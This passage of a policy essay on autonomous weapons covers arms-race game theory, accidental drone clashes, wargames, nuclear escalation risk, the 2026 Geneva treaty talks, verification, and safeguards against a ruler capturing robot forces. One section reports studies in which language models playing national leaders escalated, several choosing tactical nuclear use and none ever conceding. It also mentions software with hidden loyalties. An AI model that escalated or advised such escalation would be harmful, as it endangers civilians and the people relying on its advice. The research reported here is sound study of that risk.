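Let *g* = 6, *c* = 2, *L* = 10 and *d* = 4. If B keeps people, A scores 4 by removing them and 0 by keeping them. If B removes them, A scores −4 by removing them too and −10 by keeping them. A does better by removing people whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore remove people and score −4, although both would have scored 0 by keeping them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation Altmann and Sauer fear.

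If *c* is raised to 8, a force without people causes its owner more trouble than its speed is worth. A state that removes people while the other keeps them scores −2, so A prefers to keep them as long as B does. But if B removes them, A still does better by removing them too, scoring −4 instead of −10. Mutual restraint and a race are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state believes about the other. With these numbers, A should remove people once it thinks there is more than a 25 percent chance that B has already done so.

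The outcome depends on two comparisons:

| | Shared accidents cost less than being slower (*d* < *L*) | Shared accidents cost more than being slower (*d* > *L*) |
|---|---|---|
| Going first pays (*g* > *c*) | Both remove people | Each tries to go first, so that the other will hold back |
| Going first does not pay (*g* < *c*) | Restraint if each trusts the other, otherwise a race | Both keep people |

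Repeated contact can also support restraint when the side that goes first has an advantage. In the first example, a state that secretly removes people from control gains 4 a year until its rival finds out and does the same, after which both lose 4 a year. Over ten years, the cheating state comes out ahead only if it keeps the change secret for more than five. But the change may be a software setting that outsiders can't see. States that would both prefer restraint could end up racing because neither can prove that it has kept people in control.

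### Split-second decisions in a crisis

Altmann and Sauer argue that sunlight glinting off metal, a malfunction or an unexpected manoeuvre could start a fight between two automated forces facing each other in a crisis. Two groups of drones patrolling a tense border, 500 metres apart and each flying towards the other at 50 metres a second, would meet in five seconds. If one group turned suddenly, the other group's software would have to determine whether this was an attack, because a swarm that waited for a person to decide might be destroyed before it could fire.

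Engineers can test their own swarm, but they have to guess how it will interact with the enemy's, because no state will share its software with a rival. Even very reliable systems can fail if they meet often enough. If each encounter has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a mistaken attack and there are 100 encounters a day, the chance of at least one mistaken attack within a year is about 97 percent.

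Altmann and Sauer give a civilian example from the stock market. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by about 9 percent during the day, most of it within minutes, partly because trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could follow. Prices recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. An automatic five-second pause in one important futures market had helped to stop the fall, but no comparable authority can order two armies to pause.

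The comparison with automated trading holds for how trouble starts. Programs designed by different owners, each reasonable by itself, can amplify one another's reactions in ways that none of the designers foresaw. The comparison is less convincing for how far the trouble spreads, because a trading program can place thousands of orders without using anything up, while drones have to fly to their targets and soon run out of ammunition. An accidental battle between two patrols might be over in minutes, and political leaders could then decide what to do next. The clash is much more likely to become a war if other forces, such as missile batteries, have orders to respond to it automatically. Unlike the most absurd trades of that afternoon, which the exchanges later cancelled, the sinking of a ship cannot be reversed.

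Existing rules for encounters at sea and in the air also fit these machines badly. According to Breaking Defense, Tom Shugart, a retired US submarine commander who organised a wargame on the subject, found that some agreements require precautions an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as posting lookouts, and others cover only crewed craft.

Autonomous weapons might also make deliberate attacks more tempting. Altmann and Sauer argue that a swarm puts none of the attacker's soldiers at risk, can be cheap, and is hard to stop because it comes from many directions at once. None of these qualities would be decisive alone, but together they give an advantage to the side that attacks first. The salvo example in the last section showed how large that advantage could be when launchers are vulnerable. Geography can greatly reduce it. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) describes a wargame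 about a war over Taiwan in which long-range submarine drones were useful for surveillance and for attacks at narrow passages, but were vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait and not decisive.

### Commanders' dislike of unpredictable weapons

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who later worked on autonomous-weapons policy at the Pentagon, gave a reason to be more optimistic in *When Speed Kills* (2019). Commanders want weapons that behave as expected. A swarm that might attack its own side, or start a battle the commander wanted to avoid, is a bad weapon even if it reacts quickly. In the two-state example, Horowitz in effect argues that *c* is large.

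Armies have sometimes behaved as he expects. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, heavily automated American Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The US Army then tightened human control over the system. Ukrainian crews still steer nearly all their ground robots, although their army has strong reasons to save labour.

But armies accept many accidents when they want a weapon badly enough. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. The programme was under pressure to meet its schedule and carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The Pentagon had years to test the Osprey in peacetime, and an army that is losing a war will accept more risk.

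Horowitz's argument is a good reason to expect armies to reject erratic weapons, but it is a much weaker reason to expect them to avoid reliable weapons that interact badly. A commander can test a swarm for years and find it perfectly predictable, yet still have no idea what it will do when it first meets a foreign swarm.

### When a drone goes down

Some evidence supports the earlier suggestion that losing machines instead of soldiers makes revenge less likely. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He gave groups of national security professionals similar fictional crises in which the enemy shot down either a crewed aircraft or a drone. The players who lost a drone retaliated less forcefully. Players were also more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft on risky missions.

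A real case resembled this experiment. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth more than $100 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved air strikes in response, then called them off shortly before they were due to begin. He said he had learned that about 150 people might die, which would not be proportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. The United States reportedly carried out a cyberattack instead. In December of that year a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States bombed the militia it blamed, and after a crowd attacked its embassy in Baghdad, it killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Many other things had changed by then, but the stronger response after an American's death than after the loss of a drone fits Lin-Greenberg's finding.

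Roughly 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025. NATO aircraft shot some of them down, and Poland called for consultations with its allies, but no NATO member attacked Russia in response.

These cases are only partly reassuring. If drones make incidents five times as frequent, and each incident is a quarter as likely to escalate, the total risk of escalation still rises by a quarter. In all of these cases, people also had hours or days to decide how to respond. Trump had time to call off the strikes, which an automated system might have launched before he could intervene.

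### Wargames with automated forces

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame in which the speed of both sides' autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The players could choose how much autonomy to give their machines, and some used the settings to signal resolve. A state that switches its forces to automatic tells its enemy that an attack will bring an immediate response, but it also gives up the chance to recognise a mistake. RAND suggests that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because a state that puts its soldiers in danger shows how committed it is.

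The wargame shows that informed players can persuade themselves to choose settings they later regret, but a single game cannot show how often such escalation would happen.

In early 2023, the think tank CSIS ran crisis games in which it randomly varied how much AI a rival great power appeared to have. Its report, *Algorithmic Stability*, found that this had no observable effect on the players' strategies, which still combined diplomacy, economic pressure and influence campaigns, as governments have long done. This is evidence against the idea that fear of a rival's AI is enough to make leaders reckless. The games did not test the split-second interactions that Altmann and Sauer describe, because people made the decisions at their own pace.

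### Language models in simulated crises

Governments may also ask AI for advice during a crisis. Researchers have studied this mainly with language models, which could influence the people who decide how to use drones, though the models do not fly drones themselves.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, an early experiment by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), eight copies of the same language model each led an imaginary country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack and others with no conflict. All five models tested, now several generations old, escalated to some degree, often suddenly. The simulated countries tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and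 colleagues, 2024) compared players simulated by language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) found that newer models did not behave more peacefully. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play the leaders of rival superpowers in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Both leaders moved at the same time, and each announced an intention that it did not have to follow.

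| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Games that reached all-out nuclear war on its side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last figure for GPT-5.2 comes from simulated accidents rather than its own choices. Each turn, the computer had a small chance of replacing a leader's action with a more aggressive one, and only that leader knew it was a mistake. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, and 86 percent had at least one accident. Twice, GPT-5.2 chose a severe action short of all-out war, and an accident escalated it to all-out war.

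GPT-5.2 also escalated far more under deadlines, using tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. If military advisers relied on such a model, tests without time pressure could make it look much safer than it would be in a real crisis. None of the three models ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

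*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, found more restraint. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions based on 151 scenarios. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. The models were also inconsistent. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of questions, and for 24 percent the answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An officer who asked a model the same question twice might therefore get contradictory advice.

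The design of the tests probably explains much of the difference. Jensen and colleagues asked single questions, while Payne's models faced an opponent who kept escalating. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, point to the players' goals. In their game, two nuclear-armed states run by AI found peaceful ways out of a border crisis, even after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. The states fought a nuclear war only when one had instructions to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let the models write their own moves instead of picking from a menu, so they cannot say which difference from Payne's design mattered. Still, a real government would probably give its AI a goal much like the one that led to war.

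### Robots and nuclear forces

Conventional robots could make nuclear war more likely even if no machine controls a nuclear weapon. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) identifies two ways this might happen. AI could influence the information and advice that reach a leader, or help conventional weapons find and destroy nuclear forces.

The first danger is greatest for states that can launch missiles within minutes, such as the United States and Russia. A leader may have too little time to check an automated warning, and people tend to trust a machine's output even when they should question it. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. Such warnings now pass through more software. *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* (Ariga, 2026) describes how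 data about a missile launch near Korea would probably pass through several automated steps before reaching a person. States that store their warheads separately from their missiles, as China and India usually do in peacetime, have more time to find a mistake.

Swarms could also threaten a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If its leaders think a swarm could destroy their missile launchers, bombers or radars, they may feel pressure in a crisis to use their nuclear weapons while they still can. Altmann and Sauer note that even small drones could damage antennas, sensors and air intakes, and that the prospect of an attack could make the other side nervous even if it seemed unlikely to succeed.

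Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024 lists a mass attack by aircraft, missiles or drones as a possible reason to use nuclear weapons. Ukraine tested that threat on 1 June 2025, when it used 117 small drones that it had smuggled into Russia on lorries to attack air bases housing nuclear-capable bombers. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed around half of them. Russia responded with conventional attacks. The raid shows that cheap drones can damage part of a nuclear force without leading to nuclear war. But Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, and it could see that Ukraine had no nuclear weapons with which to follow up.

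SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals like Russia's to survive such attacks for now, because destroying submarines, hardened silos and many air bases at once would still take enormous force. Smaller arsenals, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. These countries could respond by building more weapons or keeping them ready to launch, and either step would alarm their neighbours. China's worry about advanced American conventional weapons is probably already one reason for its nuclear build-up.

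A separate RAND study for the US Air Force found that a single new technology rarely causes deterrence to fail, and that the greatest danger comes from several used together. If so, a drone swarm alone is unlikely to start a nuclear war, but it might if it coincided with a cyberattack on warning satellites and a misleading AI assessment within the same hour.

### How a foreign race could weaken safeguards at home

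Pressure from a foreign rival could also make it easier for someone to capture a robot force at home. Auditors need time to search software for hidden loyalties, and lawyers need time to decide what the machines should do when courts and a president disagree. Officials who believe the rival will deploy first are likely to see both delays as dangerous. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that would roughly halve the staff of the Pentagon office that oversees realistic testing of new weapons, to 46 people. He said this would save money and speed up deliveries. That office mostly checks whether weapons work, not whom they obey, but an army that doesn't have time to test whether its weapons work is unlikely to spend long checking them for hidden loyalties.

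An army competing on speed may also remove human operators so that its robots can respond to a foreign swarm in time. The same robots could then clear a crowd from a square in the capital without any operator taking part. If operator control is only a setting, a leader could turn it off during a foreign crisis and leave it off. Secrecy adds to the problem because an army that hides its software from foreign spies usually hides it from most legislators and journalists too.

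Fear of foreign enemies encourages some useful protection. A state that expects cyberattacks will guard its command links and search its suppliers for spies, which also hinders domestic hackers and disloyal engineers. These measures do little to stop a head of state who already has the passwords, and they make the robots obey him more reliably, whatever he orders.

A ruler's fear of his own soldiers could start the international race to remove human operators. In the second version of the two-state example, a state that removed people while its rival kept them scored −2, so both states preferred to keep them. Suppose one ruler also gains 3 because robots without operators would help him stay in power. He now scores 1 by removing people and 0 by keeping them, so he removes them even though his rival has not. The rival has no such motive, but it now scores −4 by removing people and −10 by keeping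 them, so it removes them as well. An elected government could therefore dismiss operators who might have refused an unlawful order, in response to a foreign dictator's fear of his own soldiers.

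## International arms control for swarms and autonomous weapons

Two states that both prefer to keep people in control of their combat robots could agree to do so. Governments have discussed such an agreement in Geneva since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with 128 members. The members add protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. They adopted the latest protocol in 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

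### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held their Seventh Review Conference from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November. Many delegations wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, but the conference told a group of government experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and to report in 2028. According to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the experts will meet for ten days in each of the next two years, starting on 1 March 2027, and will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

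Jurist reports that the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward". It is a step beyond the experts' previous task, which was only to draw up "elements" that an instrument might contain. But the experts must also reach consensus on their recommendation, so any state that blocked negotiations in 2026 can block a binding protocol in 2028.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording was cut back during the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. At about two in the morning, the proposal on the screen was still to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both had been cut by half past three.

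The consensus rule gives every member a veto in practice. Russia used it to block the agenda on the first day and also to keep out observers, including the European Union, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The rule has a serious purpose, because a protocol that Russia, China and the United States had helped to write would restrain far more robots than one they ignored. However, it also lets the least willing member set the terms.

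The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block it. On 29 October its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. The resolution is not binding, and because an "instrument" need not be a treaty, not all of the 163 states that voted for it support one.

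Halfway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, although Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) found 76 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. Seventy of them were CCW members, which is more than half of the 128 members but less than two thirds.

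### What the main states want

The United States wants voluntary guidelines and has proposed finishing a first version by the end of 2029. In a paper for the conference, it argued that governments can revise them as technology changes and apply them without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. Russia maintains that the existing laws of war are enough. Supporters of a treaty reply that those laws place duties on states and individuals, and that it may be unclear who has broken them when a machine chooses the target.

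China abstained in October. It has still expressed support for a new protocol, or at least willingness to accept one, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of reporting by *The Guardian*. The protocol may restrict China little if it is as narrow as the ban China proposed in 2022. India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and has called a binding treaty premature, but it was not among the five opponents in 2026.

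Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the other side and asked for a draft protocol within a year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) reports that in October France and Germany had joined Ireland's call for a strict negotiating mandate. In Geneva, however, France proposed a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. According to Stanciuc, diplomats told *Politico* that Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

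The experts have an agreed text to build on. In September they recommended that states limit an autonomous weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its use, and make it possible to switch the weapon off where feasible. American and Russian diplomats had several stronger clauses removed on the last day of those talks, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report by China's state news agency relaying *The Washington Post*. The deleted clauses required that the weapons behave predictably and reliably and that people review AI-identified targets before an attack.

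### What a treaty could limit

The proposals differ in which danger they address. The table gives a rough judgement of five possible limits, assuming that states comply.

| Limit | Slows an arms race? | Prevents accidental escalation? | Hinders domestic misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person must decide on each attack | Yes, in speed | Yes | Partly |
| No autonomous attacks on people | Little | Little | Yes |
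| Maximum swarm size | Little | Partly | Little |
| Maximum number of robots | Yes, in numbers | Partly | Only if very low |
| No robots near borders or nuclear forces | Little | Yes | No |

Many campaigners want a treaty to require meaningful human control, which means that people with enough knowledge and time choose the targets and decide whether to attack them. This rule would remove the advantage of letting machines fire first and give people a chance to notice a false alarm. Navies would insist on an exception for guns that shoot down missiles, since crews may have less than a minute to react. Armies would want the same exception for interceptor drones, so the rule might not cover the machines that are becoming autonomous fastest.

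How much a treaty requiring "meaningful human control" would hinder a ruler depends on what counts as "meaningful". If approving an attack takes five seconds, one person can approve 720 an hour, and a ruler who wants to carry out 10,000 attacks in an hour needs only 14 people to approve them. If each decision takes five minutes, he needs more than 800. A treaty that only required a person to click to approve each attack would therefore leave him very few people to persuade.

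**Attacks on people.** The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and to restrict the others to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and missile launchers, but not a house that soldiers are using. The ban would not slow the competition to automate weapons much, because the pressure to remove human control is strongest where machines fight machines. It also would not prevent two automated patrols from starting a battle by mistake.

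But this is the limit most relevant to repression. Software that detects people is common, and a ruler could have it installed later. Under a ban, though, he would have to ask engineers to build and test something openly illegal, which would give them a chance to refuse or warn others. Without a ban, his army could buy the same capability years in advance as ordinary equipment.

If a treaty limited swarms to 100 machines, a state could still own a hundred such swarms and join them with a software change. The limit might keep an accidental clash small if states respected it in peacetime, but it would hardly protect civilians, since drones do not need to coordinate to kill unarmed people.

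**Total numbers.** The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed in 1990, capped tanks, artillery and aircraft and led its members to destroy more than 50,000 pieces of equipment. A similar cap on robots would limit the build-up directly, but it would do less to prevent accidents. In the earlier example, halving the number of encounters would lower the chance of at least one mistaken attack in a year only from 97 to 84 percent.

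A cap would also have to be extremely low to prevent a coup, because a few hundred robots might be enough to seize a capital if the other forces stood aside. No state that fears invasion would accept a limit that low.

**Deployment.** Keeping drones away from a border gives people more time to respond. The two drone patrols described earlier, 500 metres apart, would meet in five seconds. If each side stayed 25 kilometres back from the border, they would take more than eight minutes to meet, enough time for an officer to telephone the other side. A similar zone around nuclear bases might calm fears of a surprise attack, but it would not stop a determined attacker. Ukraine, for example, used lorries to smuggle drones close to Russia's bomber bases.

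Keeping robots away from the border does not protect the country's own population from them, because the army has to station them elsewhere, possibly closer to the capital.

States could also start with confidence-building measures. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) distinguishes these from arms limits because they rely on transparency and cooperation. Neighbours might, for example, announce large drone exercises or agree on how patrols should behave when they meet. Such steps are probably the easiest to agree on while the larger talks are stuck, because neither side would have to give up any weapons.

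### Checking what the software does

Arms inspectors have mostly relied on things they can measure. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart with a radiation detector because their warheads were arranged differently and so produced different neutron patterns. Fujimoto and Benz give this example and argue that AI has no equivalent measurement. Researchers are studying what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

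A drone that waits for a person's approval to attack can be physically identical to one that does not. Even if inspectors read the code and found it lawful, the owner could install another version minutes after they left. Few armies would let foreigners read the code, since an enemy who knows how a drone recognises tanks can work out how to disguise its tanks.

Altmann and Sauer suggest checking attacks instead of weapons. Their "glass box" is a secure record of each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered, and when. The state would keep the record secret unless an international body had reason to ask for it. As soon as the attack was over, the state could deposit a short code calculated from the record. If anyone later altered even one video frame, the record would no longer produce the same code, which would reveal the forgery.

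Inspectors could check a random sample of attack records instead of examining every attack. If one attack in a hundred broke the rule, a sample of 300 records would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one violation.

That calculation assumes that the state recorded its illegal attacks. A cheating army could switch the recorder off, or keep some drones without one. Inspectors would notice a missing record only if they knew about the attack and whose drone carried it out, and they often cannot tell from wreckage even whether a person chose the target. A record also cannot prove that the operator thought about the decision, because someone who approves everything on the screen leaves much the same record as someone who looks carefully and agrees.

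The glass box also works only after the event. It might help show that a border clash was an accident, but it could not prevent the first shots, and after a successful coup the usurper would control the records.

For these reasons, random checks of a state's records are a poor way to catch a determined cheat. They may still be worth having between two states that would both prefer restraint, because their main problem is that neither can prove it has kept people in control. A state that volunteered its records for checking would offer some proof.

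### Counting machines, factories and parts

If a treaty limited all military robots, inspectors would not need to determine which were autonomous. They could count uncrewed warships and large aircraft much as they once counted tanks. They could probably also count heavy ground robots, although an army can hide those in ordinary garages.

Small drones are nearly impossible to count. If each came in a 24-litre box, 10,000 of them would fit into four large shipping containers.

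Factories are not much easier to monitor. Nuclear weapons require large, unusual plants, whereas hundreds of Ukrainian companies work on drones and ground robots. The interceptor makers alone could build about 180,000 drones in three months, so a state that had kept within its limit could exceed it soon after a crisis began. A factory that makes farm drones could also switch to military ones without looking very different.

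Most of the parts in an attack drone, including its motors, batteries and cameras, also have civilian uses in toys, tools and phones. Exporters can still restrict the supply of parts, as China did to Myanmar's rebels, but in that case one powerful exporter was helping a government. An exporter would have less reason to cut off a government that was a good customer.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial model, because its inspectors visit civilian factories that make chemicals with both peaceful and military uses. Inspectors under a robot treaty might similarly count the warheads and fuses produced for small drones, since these parts have few civilian uses. Drone crews can improvise some of them, so the count would be incomplete. Inspectors might notice that a state was preparing to arm another million drones, but they would be unlikely to notice a few thousand set aside for a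 coup.

### Lasers, landmines and poison gas

A 1995 CCW protocol prohibits the use of lasers designed to blind people permanently. States adopted it before any army had used such lasers in war, and 111 states had joined it by May 2026. Campaigners cite it as evidence that governments can act early. But blinding lasers were a narrow class of weapon that few generals thought they needed, while autonomous weapons include many kinds of machine, some of which armies already rely on for air defence.

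Landmines are a closer comparison because armies used them widely and a mine is the simplest autonomous weapon. After the CCW's members agreed only on restrictions in 1996, Canada and other governments went outside the CCW to negotiate a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. They finished it in 1997, little more than a year after Canada proposed it. About 160 states belong to the treaty, and they have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined.

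The mine ban has weakened as members have begun to fear invasion. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave, and Ukraine said it was suspending its obligations. All six border Russia, which had remained free to use mines. States that gave up autonomous weapons while a neighbour kept them would face the same temptation, and they might rearm faster, since updating software takes less time than rebuilding a stock of mines.

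Some groups now want to leave the CCW for a similar process, according to *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A treaty among willing states would not directly restrain an American, Russian or Chinese programme. It could still make autonomous attacks on people disreputable and stop its members from selling the machines to governments likely to use them at home. Those effects seem to have some value even if the largest armies stay out, although the treaty would do very little to slow a race between them.

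The taboo against poison gas is stronger, and almost every state belongs to a treaty that bans it and provides for inspections. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. International investigators found that its air force used sarin in 2017 against the town of Khan Shaykhun. The treaty deprived President Assad of most of his stock and made further use riskier, since the United States responded with missile strikes, but it did not stop him from gassing people in his own country.

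### Calling swarms weapons of mass destruction

Kallenborn argues that armed, fully autonomous swarms should be treated as weapons of mass destruction because they could kill many people and are unable to spare civilians. In 1948, a UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction as nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, along with any future weapon of comparable destructive effect, which could include such swarms.

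Classifying swarms as weapons of mass destruction would not by itself make them illegal. States banned chemical and biological weapons through separate treaties, and they have never agreed on a universal ban on nuclear weapons. The label might still increase the stigma around swarms and make foreign governments more willing to act against a ruler who used one on his own people.

However, it would be hard to set the number of drones at which a swarm becomes a weapon of mass destruction. Ten are plainly too few. The same label would apply to swarms that attack only tanks and swarms that hunt people, so governments that depend on drones for their defence would probably reject it. The label might even attract rulers who want the prestige or deterrent power of such a weapon. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would stigmatise the worst use without requiring a threshold number of drones.

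### Coups and protests outside the CCW

None of the texts under discussion in Geneva was designed to stop a government from using robots to hold power. According to a UN transcript, a speaker at a preparatory meeting described the conference's task as helping to develop the rules "applicable in armed conflict". The CCW's members extended the convention to civil wars in 2001, but the amendment excludes "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots".

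The boundary matters a great deal for the cases in which soldiers' refusal has protected people. A protocol could apply to a civil war like Myanmar's if the state had joined, but not to a crackdown on a peaceful crowd like those in Leipzig or Beijing. A coup might count as an armed conflict if the army split and its robot units fought each other for long enough, but not if robots surrounded a parliament without firing.

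The experts' December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE LAWS *Rolling Text* (2025), also covers lawful conduct in war but does not address who may command the weapons at home. It calls for states to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and to test weapons in realistic conditions. It makes states, individuals and "parties to armed conflict" responsible under international law.

Campaigners have noticed part of the gap. The British group Article 36 (2024) complained of "critical gaps" on ethics and human rights in an earlier draft. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2025) asked the experts to consider weapons that target people under human rights law as well as the laws of war, and to address the danger that biased designs would discriminate against particular groups. The ICRC (2026) warned in August that anti-personnel autonomous weapons could spread "to contexts beyond armed conflict".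 Both organizations are mainly concerned with how police or soldiers might use the weapons. A treaty could address that danger and still ignore the danger that one faction captures the whole force.

Human rights law already covers much of what a ruler might do with robots. UN principles from 1990 allow law-enforcement officers to shoot to kill only when this is "strictly unavoidable" to protect life. Killing peaceful demonstrators is therefore illegal whether a person or software chooses the victims. The law is hard to enforce against a ruler who has captured the robots, because he may also control the police and the courts. Foreign prosecutors might charge him years later if he lost power.

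A treaty can help prevent a government from using weapons at home by banning possession. The landmine and chemical weapons treaties forbid members "under any circumstances" to make, keep or use the weapons, so a government that complies has none to use on its own people. The protocol on blinding lasers bans use and transfer but lets states build the weapons. If the Geneva talks produce only limits on use in war, an army could keep a large stock of autonomous anti-personnel weapons and comply fully until a ruler turned them on his own citizens.

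The Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare but allows police to use it against rioters. Governments could ask for a similar exception for police robots in a treaty on autonomous weapons, and some would probably describe their armed robots as crowd-control equipment.

A total ban on autonomous weapons that target people would make it harder to use robots against a population, but it would not prevent the capture of remotely controlled robots or the use of autonomous ones against loyal forces' tanks. Requiring human control would not solve this either. In September the experts agreed that autonomous weapons should operate under responsible human command, but a general who seized the command network and personally approved every attack would also be exercising human control.

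## Domestic safeguards on who commands military robots

The weapons talks in Geneva leave each state to decide who may command its robots at home. Forethought's report has the fullest list of proposals for preventing the robots' capture. Davidson and his co-authors concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but they expect them to help because many people who might seize power would try only if they had an easy opportunity. They also think a leader would find it harder to justify scrapping a safeguard that works without imposing much burden and that others understand.

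### Splitting command

One proposal is to prevent any single person from directing enough robots to stage a coup. An army could do this by keeping its ordinary hierarchy, with junior officers each commanding a small group, so that a general can move a large force only through them. If 50 officers split a fleet of 10,000 robots equally, each has 200, and a general who wants 1,000 needs five officers to cooperate. If each has a 30 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all five obey is about 17 percent. If he needs only 400 robots, the chance that the two officers he needs both obey is 49 percent. Since a few hundred robots might be enough to take a capital when other forces stand aside, the number each officer commands near the capital matters more than the national total.

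Splitting command hinders a leader or general who relies on giving orders. It does not protect against hackers or hidden loyalties in the robots' software, because compromised software can bypass the officers. A head of state could also keep the structure but choose the 50 officers himself, or put the robots stationed near the capital into a new unit under one loyal commander.

Armies also have ordinary reasons to centralise command of their robots. In September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin work by October 2027. Such a command needs legislation, but according to the memo, if Congress does not act,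 the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

The command's stated mission is mostly to build and sustain uncrewed forces with industry. That doesn't necessarily put every drone under one general's orders. But if the same headquarters also chose the software and held the access codes, its commander would have much of what a coup plotter needs.

### Several signatures on one order

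An army could instead let large groups of robots act together but require several people to approve their orders. Forethought suggests that bigger changes to the robots' objectives should need more approvals, and that a court might be able to veto unlawful changes.

Suppose an order needs approval from three of five officials. If a plotter has an independent 10 percent chance of winning over each official, he has about a 0.9 percent chance of winning over enough of them, compared with 10 percent if one official could give the order alone. The rule can also make the army more dependable. If each official has an independent 20 percent chance of being out of reach in a crisis, too few are available about 6 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a single official. Requiring all five would be a mistake, because at least one would be out of reach in about two crises out of three.

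These figures hold only if the officials are independent, which they are not if the president appoints and can dismiss all five. In the American nuclear force, two officers in a missile launch centre must act together, which prevents either from firing alone, but the president needs nobody's consent to order a launch. The officers confirm that the order is genuine and have no authority to judge whether it is wise. Requiring multiple signatures would protect a robot force from a rogue general in the same way, but it would restrain a president only if some of the signatories answered to someone else, such as the legislature. An American president would probably argue that this violated his constitutional role as commander-in-chief.

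The rule also has to exempt defence against missiles and drones, where crews have seconds to react. It would work best for orders to use robots inside the country, which are rare and usually allow time for a telephone call.

### Suppliers, auditors and off-switches

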